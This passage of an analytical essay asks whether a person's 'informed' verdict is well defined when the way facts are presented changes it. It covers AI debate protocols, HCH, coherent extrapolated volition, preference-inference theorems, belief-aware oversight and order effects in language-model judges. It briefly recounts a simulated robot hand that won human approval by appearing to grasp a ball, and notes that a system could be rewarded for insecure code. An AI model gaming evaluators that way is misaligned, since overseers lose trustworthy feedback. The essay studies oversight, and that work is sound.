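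*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim to examine, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Honesty is then each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question, not just on average. With ρ at 4 and three levels of subclaims, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 290 debates would catch it with 99 per cent probability. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it treats human judgment as a black box.

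Both protocols represent the human as a function that always gives the same answer to the same question. The function has no memory, so the order of questions can't affect its answers. It can answer two wordings of a question differently, because they count as two questions, but then the overall answer may depend on which wording people judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer as the result of following a plan that uses these human answers. Their theorem concerns whether debate reaches that result, and someone must still write the plan.

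Stability helps if human answers are only slightly unreliable. If presentation changed the director's answer to each of the smallest questions 1 per cent of the time, then with ρ = 4 it would change the conclusion at most 4 per cent of the time one level up and 16 per cent two levels up. But if every clause that reminds her of the bankruptcy frightens her, presentation may change some answers nearly every time, and the bound becomes useless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem.

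### Do opposed informers cancel presentation effects?

Using two opposed systems makes it harder for either to win by leaving things out. In the earlier example, a single system could get either verdict by choosing which four of ten facts to show the director. If two opposed systems choose two facts each, neither can do this. But she will then see two favourable and two unfavourable facts whether eight of the ten favour signing or only two do, so she won't learn which side has more in its favour.

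To address this, Irving and colleagues suggest that one system could state a total, such as eight facts in favour and two against, and the other could challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they are less sure about other cases. The method also requires the judge to know how much each consideration should count. If the director has no settled view of how much a bad year matters, there may be no correct weight for the systems to debate.

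Opponents can also offer different wordings, which greatly reduced the framing effect among Druckman's participants. They may have more trouble offsetting differences in vividness. The case against signing includes a particular man who lost his business, while the case for signing may consist of a hundred firms that each saved a little money. The system arguing for signing can warn the director not to give the man's story too much weight, but it can't make the savings equally vivid without inventing something.

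Shorter inspections might limit these effects by leaving less to present. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how little of a debate a judge needs to read. In its main proof, the judge checks only the one step the opponent disputes. Checking one step is useful for a calculation, but a director who reads one disputed clause may still have to judge whether its risk is acceptable.

Informers who argue opposite sides therefore reduce presentation effects but don't eliminate them, and they may help less as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

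Irving and colleagues propose checking whether a debate has settled anything by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes her mind at the end, debate isn't working. This check would detect some cases where her verdict depends on presentation, but it would miss others, because a judge who settled on signing might have settled on refusing if the debate had begun differently.

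### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expected different routes to lead to different verdicts in his earlier proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He described CEV in 2004 as a goal for a very powerful AI system, which would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In his simplest example, someone chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense they want box B.

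Harder cases may not have such a clear answer, and Yudkowsky introduced terms for describing them:

- *Spread* means that the prediction has several likely outcomes. If chance differences lead the director to sign in 70 per cent of extrapolations and refuse in 30 per cent, her extrapolated wish is spread out.
- *Muddle* means that her wishes contradict themselves. Yudkowsky imagines someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. Bykvist's example of the person who will regret either marrying or staying single is a more serious case.
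- *Distance* means how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

Under CEV, the AI system acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and are fairly predictable and consistent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes on some matter depended heavily on how information was presented, the system would not act on that matter, so CEV doesn't need to find one informed verdict on everything.

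But somebody has to decide how to measure agreement. Suppose nine written briefings lead to approval and one film leads to rejection. Giving each briefing or film equal weight produces 90 per cent agreement, but giving each medium equal weight produces 50 per cent. If the system required 80 per cent agreement to act, it would act under the first count but not the second. Its designers also have to decide which changes to make to people, in what order, and whose wishes to include.

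Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people in the way they themselves would wish. But working out that wish requires an initial procedure, and two different ones might each produce people who approve of the one that produced them. Critics add that even someone's mood on hearing an argument could affect which arguments she later trusts, so very little agreement might be left. Defenders reply that the results could differ widely and all still be good, so picking a reasonable procedure at random might be acceptable. This is a fair defence of CEV as a plan, but it gives up the idea that there is one right answer.

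### Simulated reflection

In 2012 Paul Christiano published a formalisation of *indirect normativity*, Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find the right goal instead of specifying the goal itself. Christiano's procedure starts with data detailed enough to pick out a mathematical model of a particular person, then places that model in a simple simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer. The simulated person can think for a very long time, run simulations of other people and develop better ways to reason. Whatever goal she finally writes down becomes the AI system's goal. No real computer could run this procedure, but the AI system could still make educated guesses about the result, much as mathematicians can estimate numbers they can't calculate exactly.

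This is far more definite than an ordinary briefing. Once someone has fully specified the person, the environment and the rules, the output is a particular mathematical object, as long as the process finishes. But someone has to choose the person, the day on which to model her, what she first sees on the screen and what counts as a final answer. A message that begins with the bankruptcy might start her on a different train of thought from one that begins with the saving, and each version would have its own definite output.

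She can deal with this better than a real director could. She could simulate herself with each message, compare the results and look for mistakes. If the two versions still disagreed, she could choose a rule for combining their verdicts. At least the choice would be her own, but it might depend on which message she had read first.

Christiano also proposed HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person answering a question may put further questions to copies of herself, who may consult copies in turn. HCH is the ideal that iterated amplification tries to approximate. Irving and colleagues argue that amplification and debate should have similar theoretical power, because each corresponds to a way of solving the problems in PSPACE.

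Suppose the director wants to understand all 300 clauses of the contract. She asks ten copies about thirty clauses each, and each of them asks thirty more copies about one clause each. This takes 311 people including herself, and nobody has to read more than a few pages. Tiredness and forgetting should affect the answer much less than if she read the whole contract. But they could easily miss a trap that depends on three separate clauses. If the clauses are scattered at random, the chance that one of the ten copies is responsible for all three is below 1 per cent. Someone could check for combinations across the groups, but only if they thought to ask about them.

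HCH doesn't specify which person to copy, how long each copy has, or what its members may send one another. It can also carry one person's framing into every copy's work. Whatever the director reads first may influence what she looks for in the contract, and in HCH it would influence her questions to every copy. If she asked only about ruin, all 310 copies could answer carefully and she would still learn little about anything else.

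### Small steps

Christiano has also suggested a more cautious approach to idealisation, in which a person improves their judgment in small steps rather than jumping to a distant version of themselves and trusting it. The director might first get a good night's sleep, then read the contract again, then hear from someone who disagrees with her. At each stage she would use her improved judgment to decide how to improve it further. She can assess each change before making it, which is an advantage over consulting a remote adviser like Railton's A+.

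But several sequences of steps may pass this test. Suppose the director now weights losses at 1.7 and would sign. She could talk to people who had lived through bankruptcies and raise the weight by 0.1 after each conversation until it reached 2.5, when she would refuse. Or she could talk to people who had missed opportunities by being too cautious and lower it by 0.1 at a time to 1.2, when she would still sign. She might see each change in either sequence as a slight improvement. Requiring each state to endorse the next rules out some sequences, but it doesn't choose between these two.

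Christiano presents the idea as a heuristic, not a definition of what is good. He thinks it is most useful for fixing obvious and urgent problems, such as a risk of extinction, and loses its value once people have fixed them. He concedes that even simple steps involve value judgments. A person is not one coherent entity, and different ways of idealising her could balance her conflicting desires differently. If a night's sleep strengthened the director's patience at the expense of her ambition, deciding to sleep on the contract would favour one desire over the other.

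### One output and authority

Designing a procedure with a single output is easy. The company could toss a coin, or accept whatever the director says after reading the clauses in alphabetical order. Either method would give one answer, but nobody would think it was what she would say if she knew the facts. To serve as the standard, a procedure's output also needs *authority*, meaning a reason to accept it over another procedure's output.

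John Rawls distinguished two ways this can happen. In a criminal trial, there is a fact about whether the defendant committed the crime, and the procedure has authority because it tends to reach the right verdict. In a fair lottery, there is no correct winner beforehand, and the draw makes someone the rightful winner. Debate about a Go move or the meaning of a clause is like a trial, so researchers can give it authority by showing that judges usually reach the right answer. The weight the director gives to a bad year may be more like the lottery. If there is no correct weight before she learns the facts, researchers can't use accuracy to choose a procedure.

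Agreement can still give the result some authority. If the director and her company agreed in advance to use the template that puts costs first, they would have a reason to act on whatever she decided after reading it. But they could just as easily have agreed to put benefits first, which would have given them the same reason to act on the opposite decision. Their agreement settles what the company should do, but it doesn't make either decision the informed one. To show that one of them is, the defender needs a reason, independent of the agreement, to prefer one procedure, such as a model of what the director really values or an idealisation with a special claim to represent her.

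## Can a model of the person or a preferred idealisation be justified as the right one?

A model of the director could supply that reason if it separated what she values from the mistakes she makes. Researchers would study how she decides, work out which of her reactions are errors, and leave those out of the model. The company would then ask the model whether to sign. Suppose the bankruptcy story makes her refuse only because it leads her to overestimate a risk. The model would use the correct figure for that risk, so its answer would be the same whichever fact she read first.

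### Telling values from errors

Armstrong uses a toy example to show why this is hard. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, he describes an agent called H that can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1). H starts by pressing B(0). If an outside observer presses a third button, X, then H switches to B(1), and if the observer presses X again, H switches back. We know H's complete program, but we can still describe what it wants in three ways:

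- H wants to press B(0), and X overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might.
- H wants to press B(1), and X frees it to do so, as if from tiresome social obligations.
- H always does what it wants, and X changes which button it enjoys pressing.

The director resembles H, with the reading order in place of X. If she wants to sign and the bankruptcy story frightens her out of it, a model of her without errors would sign. If she wants to refuse and the yearly saving tempts her into a risk she would rather avoid, the model would refuse. If the order changes how much she minds losses, neither verdict is a mistake, and removing errors would still leave her with two verdicts.

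Some readers replied that H is too simple to have values. One asked what a retractable pen prefers, since pressing its button decides whether it marks the paper. Armstrong answered that many human values are like H, because considerations of doubtful relevance sway them. He also discussed a chess program that hoards its bishops. Its goal might be to keep them, or it might be to win, in which case the program overvalues them.

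A better objection is that people learn. Another reader imagined a small child who can eat a cupcake or a cricket. At first the child eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. It seems right that the child prefers the cupcake and that eating the cricket was a mistake. But this conclusion depends on practice bringing people closer to what they want, which isn't true of everyone (a gambler may bet more as the years go by). It also requires many repetitions of the same choice, and the director may see only one contract like this in her career.

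### What the theorem says

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of the point. Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system observes what people do and infers what they want. Most methods assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and describe a person in two parts:

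- Her reward function, R, represents what she wants.
- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R fit her if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So even "she wants to ruin the company" fits everything the director does, if we also suppose that she is so bad at pursuing that goal that she acts as she actually does.

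Here are some of the pairs that would fit her:

| Account | How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Fairly well, but she overreacts to vivid stories | Profit, with some caution |
| Fully rational | She always does what she most wants | To do exactly what she does |
| Fully anti-rational | She always does what she least wants | To avoid exactly what she does |
| Indifferent | She acts this way whatever she wants | Nothing |
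| Reversed | Like the sensible planner, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants | The opposite of what the sensible account gives |

Watching her for longer would not narrow the list, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. A cautious AI system cannot solve the problem by hedging either. An earlier result that they apply implies that, whatever a system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Suppose the right decision on the contract is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. A system that always signs could fall short by 2. A system that tosses a coin averages 0, so its average shortfall is 1 whichever decision is right, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller one.

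People usually resolve such problems with Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that fits the director must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts are close to that limit, because each adds only a few lines of code to her policy. If describing her behaviour takes a million bits, these accounts might take a few hundred more.

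Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones because it also has to specify where her biases end and her values begin, so simplicity favours the silly ones. Simplicity also hardly distinguishes the sensible account from its reversal, which needs only two extra minus signs.

These results are limited because a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann state their claims for "reasonable" languages and concede that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. This is a real gap, but it offers little hope of identifying the sensible account, because whoever invented the special language would first have to know which account was sensible.

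The theorem also concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and a person may have values that her behaviour does not reveal. Carlsmith's essay on idealized values imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in the part of its code reserved for its goal. An observer who could read that part would know what Clippy wants, however clumsily it pursued paperclips. If the director's brain had such a part, an observer who was uncertain about her values would simply not know what it contained. Carlsmith assumes that human brains have no such part, and that people's values, beliefs and habits of thought are mixed together.

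Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between the accounts takes *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's values or rationality that no observation can supply. They do not claim that all the accounts are equally good. They point out that people judge each other irrational all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Resource rationality does not remove the need for them. Using it to call a bias rational because it suited the world where humans evolved would wrongly equate human goals with evolutionary fitness.

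Shared assumptions would settle much of the director's case. Nearly everyone would call it an error if she misremembered a clause or got a sum wrong. People are less likely to agree about the fear she feels after reading about the bankruptcy. An entrepreneur might call it a bias, while someone who had been through a bankruptcy might say the director finally understood the stakes.

### Choosing a model of the person

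Someone has to choose the assumptions a model needs. Charlie Steiner discusses this choice in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a bad guide once someone optimises for it. For example, a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring may teach them to tear it into smaller pieces. Researchers often apply the law to AI by contrasting what a system has learned to pursue with people's true values. Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that there are no such true values. People are physical systems, and inferring their preferences requires choosing a model of them and their surroundings. Several models can describe the same person acceptably.

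Steiner thinks an AI system should make this choice by learning how people want to be modelled, rather than by starting from principles that ignore their wishes. If the director regards her fear of bankruptcy as a useful warning, a model that filtered it out as noise would describe her in a way she rejects. Steiner acknowledges that this approach is self-referential, because the system also has to model her wishes about how to be modelled, but he considers that acceptable.

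Steiner makes a good case that a choice is necessary, but it is less clear that no choice could be the right one. Despite all the difficulties of inferring preferences, one model could still describe the director far better than the rest. Either way, his proposal does not give the company a single verdict, since she might want to be modelled as cautious after reading about the bankruptcy and as ambitious after reading about the saving. Steiner does not promise one. He wants AI systems only to fall somewhere within a fuzzy range of values that one could reasonably attribute to people, and for this contract that range may include both signing and refusing.

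He also wants AI systems to avoid pushing the world into strange conditions where models of human preferences diverge. That is sensible advice about remaking a galaxy, but two reasonable models of the director already give different answers about something as ordinary as a supply contract. One of his readers added that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past.

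Armstrong was more willing to build a single standard. In 2019 he published a research agenda for combining a person's *partial preferences* into one utility function. A partial preference is a comparison that someone makes within a simplified mental picture, with everything else held equal. The director might picture a bad year and judge that laying off ten people would be worse than cancelling a new warehouse. Researchers would collect many such comparisons and use her preferences about her own preferences to help weight them and resolve conflicts. Armstrong aimed for an adequate result and accepted that some choices in the process would be arbitrary.

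Small comparisons may well be more stable than a judgment of a whole contract. But what the director imagines probably depends on what she has just read. The choice of weights could also decide the result, as it could when averaging over briefings.

Steiner says in a discussion of his post that many of its main ideas are Armstrong's, including that human preferences are underdefined and that we can simply pick something that seems good to us. He is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with today's tools. He would rather develop techniques for learning the whole structure of such models, and he finds almost no use for utility functions in his series. His caution seems justified. A utility function will produce an answer about every contract, as would Campbell's points system for ranking lives, but neither answer shows that the person had a complete ranking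 to begin with.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A more modest model does not change the evaluator's values and represents only what she thinks the AI system did. In an early experiment, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to have grasped a ball, although the hand was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests that developers who know what an evaluator believed can credit her approval to the behaviour she thought she saw. In this case, they would reward grasping the ball rather than placing the hand in front of it.

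Lang and Forré suppose that a person judges an outcome by its features. Let λᵢ be the true strength of feature i, εᵢ the strength she believes it has, and Rᵢ how much she likes it. Then:

- The outcome's value by her standards is G = Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ.
- The score she gives it is G_O = Σᵢ εᵢRᵢ.

If developers know her beliefs and her scores, they can try to solve for R. In one example, they want to write stories for a child called Alice, who scores four stories:

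| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice story 2's features and score from story 4's leaves one unit of non-linear telling and a score of 2, so non-linear telling is worth 2. Moral lessons are then worth −1, scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. No other values fit her scores, so developers can work out her opinion of any new story from its features.

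Ambiguity remains if some change to R would leave all the person's scores the same but alter the value of a real outcome. In Lang and Forré's example, a person reviews computer code and cares about four features, including security vulnerabilities. One sample contains a vulnerability that she never notices, so her scores are compatible with any opinion of vulnerabilities, including that she likes them. A system that learned from those scores could be rewarded for writing unsafe code. The ambiguity disappears if she also reviews a sample in which she notices a vulnerability, even if she still misses the first one, provided developers know she missed it.

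This method could correct some presentation effects. Suppose the director refuses after reading about the bankruptcy because she now thinks the expected loss is twice what it really is. Developers who knew this could recover the verdict she would have given with the right figure. But the method assumes that R stays fixed, and in the difficult case R changes.

On the earlier figures, the expected saving is $1.8 million a year and the expected loss is $1 million. The director weights losses by 1.2 or 2.5, depending on which fact she reads first, so the contract scores +0.6 or −0.7. Developers who assume that her weight is always 1.2 can explain the second score only by supposing that she believed the expected loss was about $2.1 million. Developers who assume that it is always 2.5 have to suppose that she believed the loss was only $0.48 million when she gave the first score. The first group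 would conclude that she really wants to sign, and the second that she really wants to refuse.

Developers could test both suppositions by asking her what she thinks the expected loss is. If she says $1 million both times, neither explanation works. They could still keep R fixed by adding a feature such as "recklessness" and saying that she thinks the contract is more reckless after reading about the bankruptcy. But then they would have to say how reckless the contract really is. Lang and Forré themselves point out that many belief models can fit the same feedback. At the extreme, a model with "goodness" as its only feature always fits, but to specify it, developers would need to know the values they were trying to infer.

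Lang and Forré do not expect anyone to specify a real person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building it from the internal features of a large AI model.

### A language model as the evaluator

Developers already use language models as judges in place of people. They could also give a model the director's history, letters and past decisions, and ask it what she would say. The model would not tire, and it could read the contract afresh any number of times.

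But language models also have order effects. In the main test in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges compared each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Gemma, a family of models from Google, changed its preferred answer in 78.8 per cent of pairs, and Qwen, from Alibaba, in 42.1 per cent. If a judge picks one answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, two independent trials will give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 per cent. Random variation alone could therefore explain Qwen's rate, but not Gemma's. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88 per cent of the time would change its preference in 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79 per cent, of pairs.

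As with people, repeating a question in the same order distinguishes the effect of order from general inconsistency. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) applies this test to models that judge image edits. One of them, Qwen 3.5, reversed 60.9 per cent of its verdicts when the order changed but only 10.5 per cent when the question was identical, so most of the reversals in the first case were due to order.

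Newer models seem to do better, although these experiments used different tasks. In *CodeHOI* (2026), a paper on computer-generated animations of hands handling objects, four recent judges changed their preferences in 11.7 to 20.0 per cent of pairs when the order changed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8 per cent of comparisons on average.

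Models asked to judge as a particular person have similar problems. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a model judged answers as various simulated students would. Repeated sampling added little noise, but scores correlated only moderately, at 0.65 to 0.72, between the two orders in which the answers were shown. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) reports that simulated people gave consistent judgments when the question and their description stayed the same, but their preferences were sensitive to paraphrases of the description. So the director's simulated verdict could be influenced by whoever wrote her profile, and not only by whoever wrote her briefing.

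These models also represent some people better than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to predict people's preferences from their profiles. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 100, its predictions averaged between 81 and 82 in four collections of profiles, but only 77 to 78 for the worst-predicted tenth. The preferences in these collections were synthetic, so the scores may not carry over to real people. The study also compared each prediction with one recorded preference per question. That is a reasonable test for someone who has one preference, but it can't determine which of the director's two verdicts to record.

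Researchers can remove the advantage of coming first by showing a judge the options in both orders and averaging the results, or by keeping only verdicts that agree. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* describes the second rule as filtering out the instability without resolving it, since pairs with opposite winners still have no answer. If the judge is supposed to imitate a person, the instability may also be accurate. When a simulated director signs after one briefing and refuses after another, the model may be flawed, or it may be correctly predicting what the real director would do. A perfect simulation would change its verdict exactly when she did. It would be easier to use a simulation that always gave the same verdict, but somebody would have to decide which of her verdicts that should be.

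### Three ways to justify an idealisation

All these models need a standard for deciding which of the director's reactions count, and idealisation was meant to supply one. Carlsmith's essay considers whether a particular idealisation might get its authority from the facts, from the person's actual attitudes, or from the attitudes she would have after being idealised.

Full information is the best candidate for an idealisation that the facts themselves support. Someone who drinks petrol thinking it is gin gets something he doesn't want, and information would have prevented that. Carlsmith suspects that idealising owes much of its appeal to simple cases like this, where a person knows what he wants and only lacks the means to get it. But the director has two conflicting attitudes to losses, and information about the contract does not settle which she should keep.

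Carlsmith also considers a subtler reason for favouring full information, that a fully informed person has everything the world can give her and can't be missing anything. But such a person might be very strange. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that perform a computation he can't explain and are probably not conscious. Carlsmith himself would prefer happy puppies. Few people would decide whether to put down a dog by asking what it would want if it were a god. Similarly, although galaxy Joe knows far more than Carlsmith, it is hard to say whether he has discovered what Carlsmith values or has turned into something alien.

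One could respond by making the idealisation more specific, so that the director decides in a cool hour, with vivid imagination and empathy, after balancing her intuitions against general principles. Carlsmith asks why a cool hour should count for more than a hot one. We trust calm people's arithmetic because they make fewer mistakes. But if there is no independent answer about how much to mind a bad year, we can't say that calm people get it right more often, so preferring calm is a value judgment. How much weight to give simple principles is also a value judgment. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple, but that doesn't show that a person's values should be simple.

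The director could supply these value judgments herself. On this second approach, which coherent extrapolated volition partly follows, she is idealised in whatever way she now prefers. If she trusts her judgment after a night's sleep, then a night's sleep is part of the standard. This keeps the standard connected to her, but Carlsmith finds several problems:

- She may be as undecided about how to be idealised as she is about the contract, and her answer may depend on what she has just read.
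- The approach gives her preferences about procedure power over all her other preferences. Someone who wants a colleague to suffer, and also wants not to want that, has two desires, and it needs explaining why the second should win.
- It leaves no room for mistakes about the procedure. She might favour a procedure until she sees that it would make her give up something she cherishes, and then reasonably decide that the procedure was at fault.

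The third approach is to reply to the last problem that she would choose a better procedure if she were better informed. This is circular, because we would have to decide how to idealise her before we could ask her idealised version how she should be idealised. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that people would choose under the best voting system.

It does not help to require only that the idealised director endorse the procedure that produced her, because many procedures could pass that test, as with coherent extrapolated volition. Brainwashing that made her love paperclips could also persuade her that she now saw things more clearly. Adding more checks does not obviously help, because there is no natural place to stop. If the standard is what ten copies of her would want after a thousand years of thought, we would need a reason not to use a hundred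 copies or a million years instead.

None of this proves that a privileged idealisation is impossible. Philosophers have worked on the question for only a short time, so their failure to find an answer is only weak evidence that there isn't one. A defender could also hope that every reasonable procedure leads to the same verdict, but that agreement would not give any one procedure special authority.

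### Why idealise at all?

Enoch's 2005 challenge to idealising is more basic. In everyday life, we idealise to track something. We trust someone with good eyesight and a working clock to tell us the time because the time does not depend on her opinion and she is likely to get it right. A subjectivist, who thinks that a person's attitudes *make* things good for her, can't give this reason, because on that view there is nothing independent for the idealised attitudes to track. Enoch therefore suspected that subjectivists idealise mainly to escape embarrassing results, such as having to say that the petrol is good for the man who wants to drink it.

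Sobel replies that information makes a person's idea of an option more accurate. This explains why she should know what is in the glass, but not why she should also become calmer, more consistent or more imaginative, unless those changes help her understand the option. His reply also does not solve Velleman's problem of how to choose among accurate descriptions of the option.

Dale Dorsey, another subjectivist, offers a different rationale for idealising, which is to find out what the person herself really values. This fits the spirit of subjectivism better than Enoch's clock does, because what we are trying to discover belongs to the person. It works well when a passing mood hides a settled concern. If the director has always put her employees' jobs first and forgets them for an afternoon, we can say which verdict is more hers. But if she has never had to decide how much a bad year matters,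 there may be no settled concern to uncover, and this rationale gives us no basis for choosing between the weights of 1.2 and 2.5.

Another possibility, proposed in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2022, is to idealise the options but not the person, who would judge fully specified options from her present perspective. Nobody would have to consult galaxy Joe, and her own values would keep their authority. In the contract case, this is probably the most attractive of the three replies, because the director can assess the contract without becoming a different person. But someone still has to convey the fully specified options to her, and if hearing about the bankruptcy first changes her perspective, she is not judging from quite the perspective she started with.

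### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith concludes that the person has to choose. He still thinks it useful to consult imagined versions of oneself, and sometimes pictures a ghostly Joe who can travel anywhere and see how other people's lives really are, but he treats such figures as advisers. If a friend learned that his idealised self would be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self and work towards a different ideal. Even if every idealisation agreed, the person would still have to decide how to respond to that fact.

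He admits that he has not fully worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary. He points out that it differs from picking between two identical bales of hay, because the person is not indifferent. That seems true of the director, who may care a great deal whether she becomes someone who takes risks or someone who protects jobs. If she chooses caution and organises her business around it, she can base her next verdict about a contract on her own commitments, which she could not do before.

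This helps the director more than it helps someone designing a test for an AI system. A designer wants a standard that exists before the system acts, so that the system's output can pass or fail. If the standard exists only once the director chooses it, presentation can affect that choice too. She has to learn about the possible idealisations from someone, in some order, and an AI system that explained them could influence which one she adopted.

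## Which judgments hold however the person is informed?

A designer who can't justify one presentation or one idealisation can still use the verdicts that all of them lead to. If the director would refuse a contract whichever fact she read first, nobody needs to know which order was right. This suggests calling a verdict *determinate* if the evaluator would reach it after every admissible presentation, and *open* if she would reach it after only some of them. Some philosophers treat vague words in a similar way. A man with no hair is bald wherever anyone draws the line, while a man with thinning hair is bald only on some ways of drawing it.

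### A worked example

Suppose the director is choosing between three contracts, and there are only four admissible presentations. She would give these scores out of 10:

| Contract | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

A beats B after all four presentations, so the rule eliminates B. C beats A after the first and third, but A beats C after the second and fourth, so the rule doesn't rank A and C against each other. If the company signs anything that scores above 5, approval of A and rejection of B are determinate, but the verdict on C is open.

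The rule only compares scores within the same presentation, so A still ranks above B even if the third presentation puts the director in a generous mood and an 8 means less there than elsewhere. Averages are less robust. A averages 7.5 and C averages 6.25, but C comes out ahead if someone gives the first and third presentations more than twice the weight of the other two.

The rule can also settle a choice without settling a ranking. Another contract, D, might score 7, 5, 6 and 5 after the four presentations. No single rival beats D every time, since D beats A after the first presentation and C after the second and fourth. But at least one rival beats D after each presentation, so the director would never choose it. "Don't sign D" is therefore determinate, even though the rule doesn't settle D's place in the ranking.

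### Are the unranked options incomparable?

The rule suggests a reply to Sobel, who argued that an adviser with experience of very different lives would have no single standpoint from which to rank them. The reply is that some lives are *incomparable*, and a good theory should reflect this. We would distrust a definition of baldness under which losing a single hair could make someone bald, and we might equally distrust a theory of well-being that ranked every pair of lives. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others another, perhaps neither life is better for her.

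Incomparability is different from a tie. If A and C were exactly tied, a small improvement to C would put it ahead. But an improved C that scores 10, 4, 9 and 4 never does worse than the old C and still can't be ranked against A.

The reply weakens the theory, because ranking such lives was much of its point. Rosati describes full-information accounts as trying to lift people out of their limited perspectives to a bird's-eye view, from which their informed selves would want them to pursue one life, or any of several. If the informed selves disagree about the lives that people find hardest to compare, this view helps least with the comparisons people most wanted it for. It is also odd to call A and C incomparable when the director would firmly prefer one of them after every presentation. By the agreement rule, it is determinate that one of them is better, but not which one.

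Bykvist argues instead that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. Suppose the woman in his example, who will regret either marrying or staying single, would rate her married life at 6 while married and her single life at 4 while single. On his view, her married life seems better for her, although each version of her would envy the other. This gives an answer where the agreement rule gives none, but unlike that rule, it requires comparing the strength of her feelings in two different states of mind.

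### Who draws up the list of presentations?

Adding a presentation to the list can turn a determinate verdict into an open one, but not the reverse. If someone added a fifth presentation after which B scored 8 and A scored 7, B could no longer be ruled out. So anyone who wants to keep B from being ruled out needs only one presentation on the list that favours it, and anyone who wants a determinate verdict can try to have conflicting presentations removed.

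Excluding falsehoods and threats is easy to defend, but excluding an accurate presentation because it changed the director's mind in the wrong way is harder to justify. Loeb complains that full-information theories take a causal approach, based on what information would lead a person to want, and so fail to capture the idea that being informed *improves* her desires. The designer of the list has a similar problem, because a record of what each presentation leads the director to say doesn't show which changes of mind were improvements.

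How often the rule gives no ranking depends on how presentation affects people. If each presentation independently had a 90 per cent chance of putting A ahead of C, four presentations would all favour A about 66 per cent of the time, but twenty would do so only about 12 per cent of the time. With thousands on the list, the rule would almost never rank anything. But if presentation never moved a contract's score more than 10 points from its usual level, on a scale of 100, contracts that are usually more than 20 points apart would always keep their order, however long the list. The survey evidence fits this second assumption better, since most changes of question order made no detectable difference, although it isn't evidence about fully informed people. Requiring agreement among only 95 per cent of presentations would let the rule rank more contracts, but it would bring back the problem of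 how to count presentations.

Someone also has to decide what happens when a verdict is open. A cautious company might change contracts only if the new one is determinately better. If it now has B, it can move to A but not to C. If it has A or C, it has to keep it. The outcome then depends on where the company started, which is hard on people for whom the existing contract is bad.

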